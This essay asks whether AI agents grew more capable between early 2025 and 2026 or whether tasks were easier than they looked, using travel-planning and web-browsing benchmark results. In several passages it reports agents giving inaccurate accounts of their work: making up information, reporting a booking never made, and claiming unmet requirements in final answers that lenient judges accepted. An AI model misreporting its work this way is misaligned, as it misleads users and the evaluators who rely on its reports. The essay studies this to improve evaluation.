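# Have AI agents become much better at multi-step tasks in a year, or are the tasks easier than they look?

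## The question, and why two impressive scenes do not answer it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one of its first agents, Operator. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* describes the live demonstration, in which chief executive Sam Altman and three colleagues had it shop for groceries, look for concert tickets and book a restaurant table. Operator used a browser by looking at images of the page, then clicking and typing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it handed control back to the user when it got stuck, and the user took over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. OpenAI said it still had trouble with slideshows and calendars, among other things. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that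 early users found it slow, and that on a harder job, collecting data on influencers, it looked in the wrong places, struggled with spreadsheets and made up information.

A year later, at the end of January 2026, thousands of agents were posting on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported 100,000 posts after four days, along with several new religions and a plan for a strike. Together, the two scenes suggest enormous progress, because software that had needed help with the shopping seemed to be running a small society a year later.

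Agents may have become much better at multi-step tasks in the meantime, or running a forum may be easier for an agent than it looks. A grocery order has a definite right result, so a wrong address spoils it, whereas a forum post only has to be fluent and on topic. How easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) remarked that every task in the launch demonstration was already easy to do without an agent, yet Operator needed a person at hand to finish such tasks. Most people would need an afternoon to write a manifesto for a new religion, but a language model can write one in a single go.

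Alexander thought that most of what he saw that weekend was easier than it looked. The agents were much better at starting projects than at continuing them, and most projects had no followers beyond the agent that started them. He also expected this to change as agents improved. Improved ability and easy tasks may both explain part of the contrast, so the question is how much of it each one explains.

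### Agents, harnesses and multi-step tasks

At the Operator launch, Altman defined agents as systems that can do work for you independently. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the term "notoriously vague" in *Introducing Operator*, and a stricter definition helps when comparing agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes how the loop works. The user states a goal. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing rules, the goal and the record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a web page. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer.

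The harness is the software around the model. Many researchers say "scaffold" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely people in the field use both words. The model only produces text. The harness gives it tools, instructions, memory and further attempts after a failure, and enforces limits on what it may do. Memory matters most on long jobs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the harness badly shortens the record of earlier work, it can drop a decision made an hour before, and the model may then contradict that decision.

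A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. It is hard to say how much each contributes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this the most consequential open measurement problem it found.

A task is multi-step when its result depends on a chain of actions, so that an early mistake can spoil the end. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses flight booking as its example. The agent has to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. The paper separates planning (deciding on the steps and their order) from execution (carrying them out). An agent with a perfect plan can still misread one baggage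 rule and buy the wrong ticket. It can also report a booking it never made. In Anthropic's version of the example, the agent succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database, even if it writes that it has booked the flight.

By this definition, a large amount of activity is weak evidence that an agent can do multi-step tasks. If an agent writes 500 posts and none depends on the one before, it has done 500 short tasks rather than one long one.

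### Five things changed at once

Between the two scenes almost nothing stayed the same.

| | Operator, January 2025 | Moltbook, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A model built on GPT-4o | Newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Harness | A browser, worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | Each owner's own set-up, some apparently with extra messaging or memory tools |
| Task difficulty | Errands with a definite right result | Posts and comments with no fixed result |
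| Human help | Logins, payments, approvals, rescue when stuck | A prompt beforehand and an unknown amount of steering |
| Social setting | None: the agent faced a shop's website | Other agents, posting and commenting |

Human help is harder to compare than the other differences, because its visibility changed as well as its amount. Operator users knew when they had typed a password themselves, but Moltbook readers couldn't see any help an owner had given in the prompt. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* concluded that it can be impossible to tell whether a bot wrote a particular post or a person heavily influenced it, though the volume of posts suggested that bots wrote much of the site.

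The social setting makes failure harder to see. A website rejects a badly filled form, but agents on a forum will let a muddled proposal stand and may even add a friendly comment. Agents also have a great deal of human forum writing to imitate. *Welcome to Moltbook*, a sceptical post on the discussion site LessWrong, says the result looked "normal and imitative and performative".

### Ability and difficulty

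A simple formula shows why the two scenes cannot settle the matter. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers, and Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, apply it to agents. Each agent gets one number for its ability and each task one number for its difficulty. The chance of success is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

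When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. An agent of ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time on a task of difficulty 2 and 88% of the time on a task of difficulty −2. An agent of ability 4 also succeeds 88% of the time on the task of difficulty 2.

Suppose an older agent of ability 0 completed an old task of difficulty 2 in 12% of its attempts, and a year later a newer agent completes a new task in 88% of its attempts. The higher success rate could mean that the newer agent is more able, that the new task is easier, or both.

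| What changed | Newer agent's ability | New task's difficulty | Newer agent on new task | Newer agent on old task | Older agent on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 4 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Only the task | 0 | −2 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Half of each | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 50% |

An onlooker sees only the fourth column, which is the same in every row. The last two columns differ, but filling them in requires trying both agents on both tasks. Studying the new scene more closely is not enough, because the formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer note that adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted results. The scale therefore needs a fixed reference, which in practice means tasks that several agents have tried.

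The two numbers are also less pure than their names. A fitted "ability" takes in the harness and the tools along with the model, and a fitted "difficulty" takes in how strictly the test scores an answer and how familiar the task already is. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, therefore split ability in two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model + harness − difficulty)))

In this version, the jump could also be explained by a better harness. Even if the model is no better than before, a harness worth 4 extra points would raise success from 12% to 88% on the same task. Ge and colleagues use the split between model and harness to link tests that have hardly any agents in common, since the same model often appears in different tests with different harnesses.

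Simple addition assumes that a good harness helps every model equally. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) allows for cases where it does not, and where changing the harness can change which model looks strongest. A like-for-like comparison would therefore test older and newer agents on the same tasks, with the same harness and scoring. The result may not hold for another harness, so repeating the comparison with a second one is a useful check.

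Neither formula has a separate term for human help or the social setting. A person who types the password for the agent makes the task easier by removing a step, while correcting the agent halfway through makes it look more capable. If nobody checks the result, the measured difficulty drops even though the work is just as hard.

### How errors add up

The formula treats a task as a single step, but a multi-step task has many. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right would finish it 82% of the time.

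Sinha and colleagues reverse the calculation to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy on each step. For a success rate of one half, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. The gain of four percentage points might look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the task that can be completed half the time about five times as long.

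Here too, an easier task has the same effect as a better agent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task about a third of the time and a 4-step task 81% of the time. A jump from about a third to about four fifths can therefore come from a modest improvement at every step, or from a shorter task with no improvement in the agent.

Real agents depart from the assumptions behind pⁿ in ways that can raise or lower their chance of success. For example, they correct some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents corrected 66 of 201 errors on web tasks without help. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step corrected a third of its errors immediately and without extra steps, only about 3.3% of its steps would leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 20 steps would rise from 36% to 51%. Correcting half of them would raise it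 to 60%. Some of this correction comes from the harness, which can run checks and allow another attempt. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this idea furthest, breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces so that errors can be corrected piece by piece. But an agent can correct an error only if it can be detected and undone, and a payment to the wrong shop may allow neither.

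Steps are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its record already contains some of its own, though newer models that reason at length before answering did not show this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) argues that agents are so poor at spotting and undoing early errors that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* presents the philosopher Toby Ord's original model, in which an agent faces the same risk of failure at every moment. In the later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, however, Ord concluded that the risk probably falls over time, so that agents do better on very long tasks than his model had predicted.

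These claims may be less opposed than they sound. A set of tasks usually includes some that suit an agent and some that don't, so the average risk across the set falls even if an error makes each individual run worse. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, which seems right. The figures of 36% and 82% show how sensitive long tasks are to small changes, but they don't predict how any particular agent will do.

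### What each kind of evidence can show

A demonstration shows that an agent succeeded at least once, on a task that somebody picked and with whatever help was available. That refutes the claim that agents cannot do the task at all, but it is very little evidence of how often they can.

Tests with fixed tasks can supply the missing columns of the table above, provided that the tasks, harness and scoring stay the same while the agents change. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), one of a few studies that go further, varies models and harnesses separately on one set of tasks to show how much each contributes to the results. A fixed test doesn't establish whether its items are as hard as the errands they represent.

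Researchers can compare tasks from different tests by how long each takes a skilled person, counting a four-hour job as harder than a ten-minute one. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, and the grocery order and the manifesto show that they may not be. Repeated runs help show whether a success was luck, because an agent that succeeded on camera may fail the next three times. Workplace records can also show how often a person had to step in.

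Observing agents in groups is the only way to find out what they do together when nobody has set them an exercise. But it doesn't produce a success rate unless someone decided beforehand what would count as success.

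## Travel planning, from demonstration to strict test

Companies have demonstrated agents on travel errands, and researchers have built strict tests of the same kind of work, so the two can be compared. Booking a restaurant table, one of the jobs in the Operator launch, involves a handful of requirements: the restaurant, date, time and number of guests. Planning a week away involves dozens, and they depend on each other. For example, a cheaper flight may land after the last train, and a cheaper hotel may be too far from a museum that closes at four.

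### What a demonstration leaves out

The Operator demonstration was live, so OpenAI could not pick the best of several recordings, but viewers could not know which other tasks the presenters had tried and dropped. Such choices can hide a lot. If an agent gets a task right with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

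An agent that succeeds on 11% of its tries has a 69% chance of at least one success in ten, and an agent that succeeds on 35% has a 99% chance. The second agent succeeds about three times as often, but an audience that sees only the best of ten tries will usually see either one succeed. A demonstration can therefore make a weak agent look reliable and also hide later improvement.

Viewers also judge trip plans by how they read. To find out whether an itinerary works, someone has to look up each train, hotel and opening time and add up the prices, which nobody does during a product launch.

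### TravelPlanner: finished plans, hardly any correct

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated this checking. The test has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Three-day trips go to one city. For longer trips, the request names an American state and the agent chooses two or three cities in it. The agent has six search tools and a closed database of nearly four million records, but the search is easier than it sounds because 3.8 million of those records are flights. The database lists about 5,000 places to stay and 9,500 restaurants.

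A plan has to satisfy three kinds of constraint. The first kind comes from the environment. If there is no flight between two cities, for example, the agent must find another way to travel. The second kind consists of eight commonsense rules that the user doesn't state, such as that every place in the plan must exist in the database, each night away needs somewhere to sleep, and the route between cities must make sense. The third kind is the user's own demands on budget, room type, house rules (such as whether pets are allowed), cuisine and transport.

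Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for each request, spending about 12 minutes per plan. A plan counted only if it met every constraint. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because a generous budget would have allowed too many valid plans.

GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the five models tested, produced a finished plan for 93.1% of the 1,000 requests in the main test set, but only six plans (0.6% of requests) met every constraint. The other four models produced no correct plans when they had to find the information themselves.

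Much of the trouble began while the agent was gathering information, before it started planning. For seven-day trips, the students' plans each drew on four flight searches, while GPT-4-Turbo recorded fewer than one in its notes on average. When information was missing, the agent left details out or made them up. In one failed run, it kept searching with the wrong dates even though every search came back empty, and it eventually stopped without a plan.

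Xie and colleagues also ran an easier version, in which they chose the cities and gave the model all the information it needed. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 0.6% to 4.4%. The model was the same, so this sevenfold gain came entirely from the easier task. But it still failed on more than 95% of the tasks. Its plans passed 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of plans passed all of them.

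More elaborate prompting made little difference. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, had a success rate between 0.4% and 0.7% on the easier version under four planning strategies, including one in which the model reviews its own failures and tries again. A simple program with no language model, which always took the cheapest option, met all of the user's demands in 31.8% of its plans, compared with 5.5% for GPT-4-Turbo on the full task. However, none of the program's plans satisfied all the commonsense rules.

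### Why a plausible itinerary fails a strict check

Suppose a plan must meet nine independent requirements, and the agent meets each of them 90% of the time. It then meets all nine in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its plans. Errors add up over a chain of actions in the same way. A traveller who checks only three of the requirements will find nothing wrong with 73% of the plans, although 61% of them fail at least one of the nine.

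The multiplication also makes improvement look dramatic. If the agent's success on each requirement rises from 74% to 92%, its rate of fully correct plans rises from 7% to 47%. The rate of fully correct plans is the right measure for deciding whether to rely on an agent, since a missed flight can ruin the rest of the trip. The success rate on each requirement is less misleading for judging how much the agent's ability has changed.

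A strict check can also reject plans that would suit a real traveller. TravelPlanner, for example, fails any trip that visits the same restaurant twice. Strict checks can accept bad plans too. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TravelEval* that an itinerary can satisfy every constraint and still zigzag across a city all day. Their test has 1,150 requests and simulates each trip from start to finish, including queues and the journey from the hotel to the next morning's first stop. Its 22 measures include accuracy, wasted time, route order and value for money. They tried seven models with four reasoning strategies, which brought no consistent improvement. As requests included more preferences, agents tended to protect numerical limits such as the budget at the expense of other things the user had asked for.

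### Leaving the constraints to a solver

Language models lose track of constraints, so some researchers pair them with a solver, a conventional program that searches for a combination of choices satisfying every condition on a formal list. In a solver-backed planner, the language model translates the request into such conditions, for instance a limit of $1,900 on the total cost of flights, hotels and meals. The solver then searches for flights and hotels that fit. If the translation is right and a solution exists, the plan cannot break any condition on the list.

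*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems with a solver score well above language models alone on TravelPlanner. It also reports that the strongest agent on ChinaTravel, a related test built on Chinese trips, combines a language model with a symbolic program.

Most of the gain comes from the harness. The model only has to translate a request, not plan a trip. The system's designers can write down the commonsense rules once for all 1,225 requests, whereas an agent without a solver has to work them out itself. A high score from a solver-backed system shows that software can plan trips of this form, which is useful to travellers, but it is poor evidence that language models have become better planners. The same caution applies to a harness that splits the planning among several agents, such as one for flights and another for hotels, because the split may account for some or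 all of the improvement.

A solver also depends on the list of conditions it receives. If the user mentions a dog but the model doesn't list a pet-friendly hotel as a condition, the solver may return a plan that fits the budget but books a hotel that doesn't allow dogs.

### Newer models on the same trips

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models on the same tasks. The test has 120 trip requests, each in Chinese and in English, and models must produce a schedule down to the minute with itemised costs. In one sample plan, three travellers take the 06:19 train from Hefei to Nanjing, reach their hotel at 07:56 and later allow five minutes for a 40-metre walk to lunch.

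The agent discovers some obstacles only by searching, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four. It can make up to 400 tool calls per trip. Code then checks the plan against every personal request and eight areas of common sense, such as opening hours and travel between stops. Zhang and colleagues ran each task four times and averaged the results.

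| Model | Commonsense areas passed, on average | Plans meeting every personal request | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.5% | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 54.3% | 29.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 42.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 58.4% | 25.1% | 0.7% |

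OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. Over those eight months, the share of fully correct plans tripled on the same tasks with the same scoring. If the whole set is treated as a single task, the formula from educational testing gives a rise in ability of about 1.4 points, enough to raise an agent's success rate on a task from 50% to 81%. This is good evidence that some of the difference between early 2025 and early 2026 was a real gain in ability.

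Scores on individual requirements rose less. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the commonsense areas, compared with 76.5% for o3. If the areas and the personal requests were independent, the scores on individual requirements would imply fully correct plans in 31% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 7% for o3. The actual rates were somewhat higher, probably because failures tend to occur on the same plans. Still, moderate improvements in several requirements at once explain most of the tripling in fully correct plans.

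The newer agent, GPT-5.2, also did more work. With reasoning (text a model writes to think a problem through before it acts) at its highest setting, it made about 224 tool calls per trip. It took nearly ten times as many turns as its predecessor GPT-5.1, which sent many calls at once. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 planned only 0.4% of trips correctly, far below the older o3. The improvement therefore includes a greater ability to use computing time, and a user who runs the same model with less reasoning may see little of it.

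Google's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did worse on trips than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten of the sixteen reasoning models in the test got fewer than 6% of the trips fully right. Some of the failures may come from the way plans are checked. Another language model converts each written itinerary into structured data for the checking code, and a mistake in that conversion can make a correct plan fail.

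Zhang and colleagues also examined 80 failed trip plans by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 101 cases in which parts of a plan conflicted, such as overlapping activities, and 86 in which the plan ignored a limit the user had not mentioned. Agents sometimes found the right fact but wrote down a wrong one, such as listing a price of 100 yuan as 150 in the itinerary. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

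The same test includes 120 shopping tasks, which are closer to Operator's grocery shopping. The agent must fill a cart with products that match the user's wishes, accounting for sizes, delivery times, coupons and the budget. The share of fully correct carts rose from 38.5% with o3 to 44.2% with GPT-5 and 54.2% with GPT-5.2. Gemini, which declined on trips, improved here from 30.8% to 45.8%. Each task has only one correct cart, and a coupon can mean that the cheapest cart includes a more expensive product. GPT-5.2 got about 85% of the individual products right, so many shoppers would accept a cart that the test rejects.

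### TREK and the needs nobody states

Of the travel tests published in 2026, TREK, by Qi and colleagues, states most precisely what a correct plan is. It has 800 tasks over an invented database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. A solution exists for 533 of the tasks. For the other 267, the agent has to refuse and correctly identify whether a place doesn't exist, no airline flies the route, or the budget is too small. Other tests from 2026 take up different difficulties, such as GroupTravelBench, which covers planning for several people.

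A plan for a solvable task passes only if it meets every applicable requirement. Among other things, it must include everything the user named, contain nothing made up, visit every city, stay within budget and opening hours, and leave enough time to travel between stops. About half of the solvable tasks have a budget only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan. All scoring uses fixed rules rather than a language model judge, and each solvable task comes with a reference plan that passes. A panel of ten researchers and five people from the travel industry rated the reference plans 4.25 out of 5 for realism.

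The panel did not try to solve the tasks under the agents' conditions, so nobody knows how often a person would produce a perfect plan. The same is true of TravelPlanner, which included the students' plans only after they had passed. A low score on either test shows that an agent is unreliable by that test's standard, but not how far it falls short of a careful person.

Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents with the same harness and a limit of 15 paid searches or submissions. The best, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, the median was 6.6%, and the weakest agent solved none. GPT-5.6 did far better on the impossible tasks, where it refused for the right reason 97.0% of the time. Refusing is easier because it takes only one decisive fact, while every part of a plan has to be right.

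GPT-5.6 failed most often on needs that travellers leave unstated. A request may mention that the trip is "with pets" or for "elderly travelers", and the agent must work out which facilities that implies. GPT-5.6 met these needs in full on only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time between two stops on the same day, affected 13.3% of plans. The agents had the information they needed, because they were told that the description of the traveller counted as a requirement, and the search results listed every facility.

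The agents did not have the list that Qi and colleagues used for scoring, and some of its entries are debatable. Under the list, for example, a photographer's hotel must offer scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages, though many photographers would be content with a bed near the sights. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources show that these groups of travellers exist, but not which facilities they need. Some of GPT-5.6's failures may therefore be reasonable choices that differ from the list. We can't tell how many, because people rated only the reference plans and not the agents' own.

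The timing failures are less ambiguous, because a free tool gave agents the exact travel time that the scoring rules required. Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still got the timing wrong on 93.8% of the tasks where timing applied. Looking up a fact is evidently much easier for these agents than building a schedule around it.

Because the database is invented, a model can also fail by using general knowledge. Amazon's Nova-Pro failed when it scheduled a visit to Hagia Sophia on a trip to Istanbul, since the database does not contain the building. The model had been instructed to use only what the tools returned, so this was a mistake, but it would be harmless to a real traveler.

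### Is the newer generation better?

All 15 agents faced the same tasks with the same harness, so TREK also allows a rough comparison by age. The table sorts the agents by the year of the documentation Qi and colleagues cite for each model, which is close to the release date but not always the same.

| Year | Agents and their share of fully correct plans | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GLM-4.7 11.8%, GPT-OSS-120B 10.5%, Kimi-K2-Thinking 6.6%, Mistral-Large-3 5.8%, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.9%, GPT-OSS-20B 3.9%, Nova-2-Lite 2.6%, Llama-4-Maverick 0.4%, Qwen3-Next-80B 0.4%, Nova-Pro 0.0% | 4.4% |
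| 2026 | GPT-5.6 46.2%, Kimi-K2.5 17.1%, GLM-5 13.1%, Gemma-4-31B 12.0%, Grok-4.3 7.5% | 13.1% |

The four best agents are all from 2026, and the median roughly triples from the older group to the newer one. But the groups differ in more than age. GPT-5.6 is the only closed frontier model in the test, while the older OpenAI models are much smaller and anyone can download them. Qi and colleagues tested no Claude models because Anthropic's service was blocked where they ran their tests.

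Comparing successive models from the same company is fairer, and the results are mixed. GLM-5 scored 13.1% and GLM-4.7 scored 11.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Kimi-K2.5 clearly beat Kimi-K2-Thinking, 17.1% to 6.6%, but the older model is a special reasoning version, and the strict format of the tools might have lowered its score. So the typical newer agent improved somewhat, and one agent was far ahead of the rest.

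The travel planning scores of 0.6% in 2024 and 46.2% in 2026 come from different tests, so they don't measure progress. TravelPlanner includes restaurants and leaves its commonsense rules unstated, whereas TREK gives the agent most of its rules but adds unstated needs. No model appears in both papers, so there is no shared reference point for comparing the scores.

Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got between 0.0% and 0.7% of DeepPlanning's trips fully right with reasoning on, and between 4.9% and 11.8% of TREK's. TREK was the easier test for those three models, so GPT-5.6's 46.2% on it does not prove progress over GPT-5.2's 35.0% on DeepPlanning. TREK may not be easier for strong agents, though, because they fail it on a requirement that DeepPlanning does not score in the same way.

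### Planning a trip and booking it

All of these tests end before anyone pays. The agent searches a fixed database, where no seat can sell out between search and purchase, and then submits a plan or a cart. Operator's users had to handle logins, payments and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors), and better planning would not have changed that. An agent that passed every check in TREK would still need a password to get past an airline's login page, and somebody would still have to decide whether to trust it with a credit card and who should bear the loss if it bought the wrong ticket.

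Access alone would not be enough either. τ-bench, which Qi and colleagues compare with TREK, puts customer-service agents inside a simulated company and checks the final state of its database. The pass rates they cite from its archive are 46.0% for airline tasks and 69.2% for retail tasks.

A mistake in a travel plan does little harm until the traveller pays, which is a good reason for a person to approve the plan first. How much time the agent saves then depends on how long a proper check takes. In 2024, agents could write a TravelPlanner itinerary in one or two minutes, while a student took 12. But the student's plan had passed every check, and a traveller with an agent's plan still had to look up the trains, opening times and prices to find out whether it worked.

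## Web and computer tasks, and how easy test items inflate scores

The travel tests give agents a closed database. Other tests have them use live websites or a full desktop, with menus, filters and forms, and some scores have been much higher. By early 2025, the makers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use, claimed success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a widely used test of web tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined in *An Illusion of Progress?* whether the agents were that good or the test was too easy.

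### What made WebVoyager easy

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Its makers modified tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, and had a language model generate more from them. Xue and colleagues suspected that many tasks needed hardly any work on the website itself, so they built a deliberately simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer. It never sets a filter or fills in a form, yet it solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

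Shortcuts alone don't explain a score of 90%. An agent that solved every task the crude agent could solve would still need to solve about 80% of the others. The scoring explains part of the rest. WebVoyager's automatic judge is a language model that looks at the agent's screenshots and final answer. Agents sometimes claim in that answer to have met requirements that they haven't, and the judge often accepts the claim. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with human raters on 106 runs by a small agent, Fara-7B. The judge passed 60% of the runs that the raters had failed.

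### Online-Mind2Web and the fall in scores

Xue and colleagues built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They began with 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions because the websites had changed. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related test and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots, so the test is easier than the open web in at least those ways.

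A task is easy if a person needs up to five steps to complete it, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need eleven or more. The crude search agent solved 22% of a sample of the new tasks. It solved nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

Each agent started on the named website and was told not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The earlier WebVoyager score for Agent-E in the table below comes from *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026).

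| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Close to 90% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | – | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | Close to 90% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% |

The easy test had hidden a large difference between Operator and Browser Use. In the formula from educational testing, the gap between 30% and 61% is about 1.3 points of ability. On a test where the weaker agent scores 90%, the same gap in ability would put the stronger one at 97%, and a slightly lenient judge could easily hide that difference.

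Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 did better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. This finding is behind the paper's title, but Xue and colleagues ran SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E on the same GPT-4o model from August 2024. They therefore showed that two newer harnesses did no better than SeeAct with that model, which doesn't mean that models had stopped improving. In their earlier blog post, which tested Claude 3.5 rather than 3.7, only Operator beat SeeAct. Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, released four months apart, nearly doubled the success rate on the same tasks, so the best-known sceptical study of web agents also contains good evidence of progress.

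Operator's remaining failures often came from small mistakes. Errors in filtering and sorting, such as a price range that didn't match the request, made up 57.7% of the failures. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on hard ones.

### Who decides that an agent succeeded

Paying people to grade hundreds of runs is expensive, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. A language model lists the task's requirements and picks out the screenshots relevant to them. It then uses those screenshots and the record of what the agent clicked and typed to decide whether the agent succeeded. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did, and OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, tells entrants to leave that account out.

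WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs. Some of its errors cancelled out, so the average gap between its success rates and the human ones was only 3.8 percentage points. But this agreement may not hold for other agents. On 106 runs by Fara-7B, Rosset and colleagues found that WebJudge agreed with their raters only 64% of the time and passed 40% of the runs that the raters had failed.

They then built a stricter judge that checks each requirement against the screenshots most relevant to it, and used it to regrade existing runs. The new grades make it possible to tell whether high scores come from lenient scoring or from easy tasks.

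| Agent | WebVoyager, original judge | WebVoyager, stricter judge | Online-Mind2Web, original judge | Online-Mind2Web, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent built on GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The GPT-5 agent's highest and lowest scores are 42 points apart. Changing the judge on the same WebVoyager runs accounts for about 20 of those points, and moving to harder tasks under the same judge accounts for the other 22. For the weaker agent, lenient scoring accounts for 37 points and harder tasks for 22. Lenient scoring raises the weaker agent's score more because that agent fails more often, which leaves more failures that can be marked as successes.

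The lowest figures are probably too low, because the stricter judge also rejected about 31% of the Fara-7B runs that people had passed. It counts a run as a failure even if a login page blocked the agent after it had done everything right. The GPT-5 agent scored 64.9% on Online-Mind2Web when Rosset and colleagues graded only how well it had worked.

Human grading isn't perfect either. After reading the stricter judge's reasons, the raters changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. They had apparently missed real mistakes, although some may have deferred to a confident explanation. Automatic judging may improve. A newer judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) also reads the requests that a web page sends. It agreed with people 97.0% of the time on runs by three of the weaker agents, SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use.

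### The newest Online-Mind2Web scores

OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) that the model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 70.9% for the agent in its Atlas browser. Browser Use's cloud agent ranks first with 97.0% in Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list of published scores last updated in April 2026. A year earlier, Browser Use had scored 30.0% with GPT-4o.

These scores come from different judges, as Browser Use wrote its own and OpenAI used another. The choice of judge can change a score a lot. Navigator, an agent from the company Yutori, scored 78.7% with human graders but 64.7% with WebJudge. A fixed correction wouldn't make the scores comparable, because Claude 4.5 scored higher with WebJudge (59.3%) than with human graders (55.0%).

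Human-graded scores are the safest to compare. They rose from 61.3% for Operator to 78.7% for Navigator, though Yutori reported Navigator's score itself. This gain is smaller than the one in the headline figures but still substantial.

Independent runs with older models give lower scores. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard tests models with a few standard harnesses, and its best result on *Online Mind2Web* is 42.3%, from GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness. With the same harness, o3 scored 39.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7%. GPT-5 scored only 32.0% with a different harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with Browser Use. HAL has stopped adding new models, so its results can't be used to check the claims for 2026.

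The 2025 finding that most new web agents fail to beat SeeAct no longer holds. The criticism of WebVoyager still applies, because an agent built on GPT-5 scored far higher on it than on Online-Mind2Web. If scores above 90% are even roughly accurate, Online-Mind2Web is also becoming too easy to distinguish between strong agents.

### Desktop tasks in OSWorld

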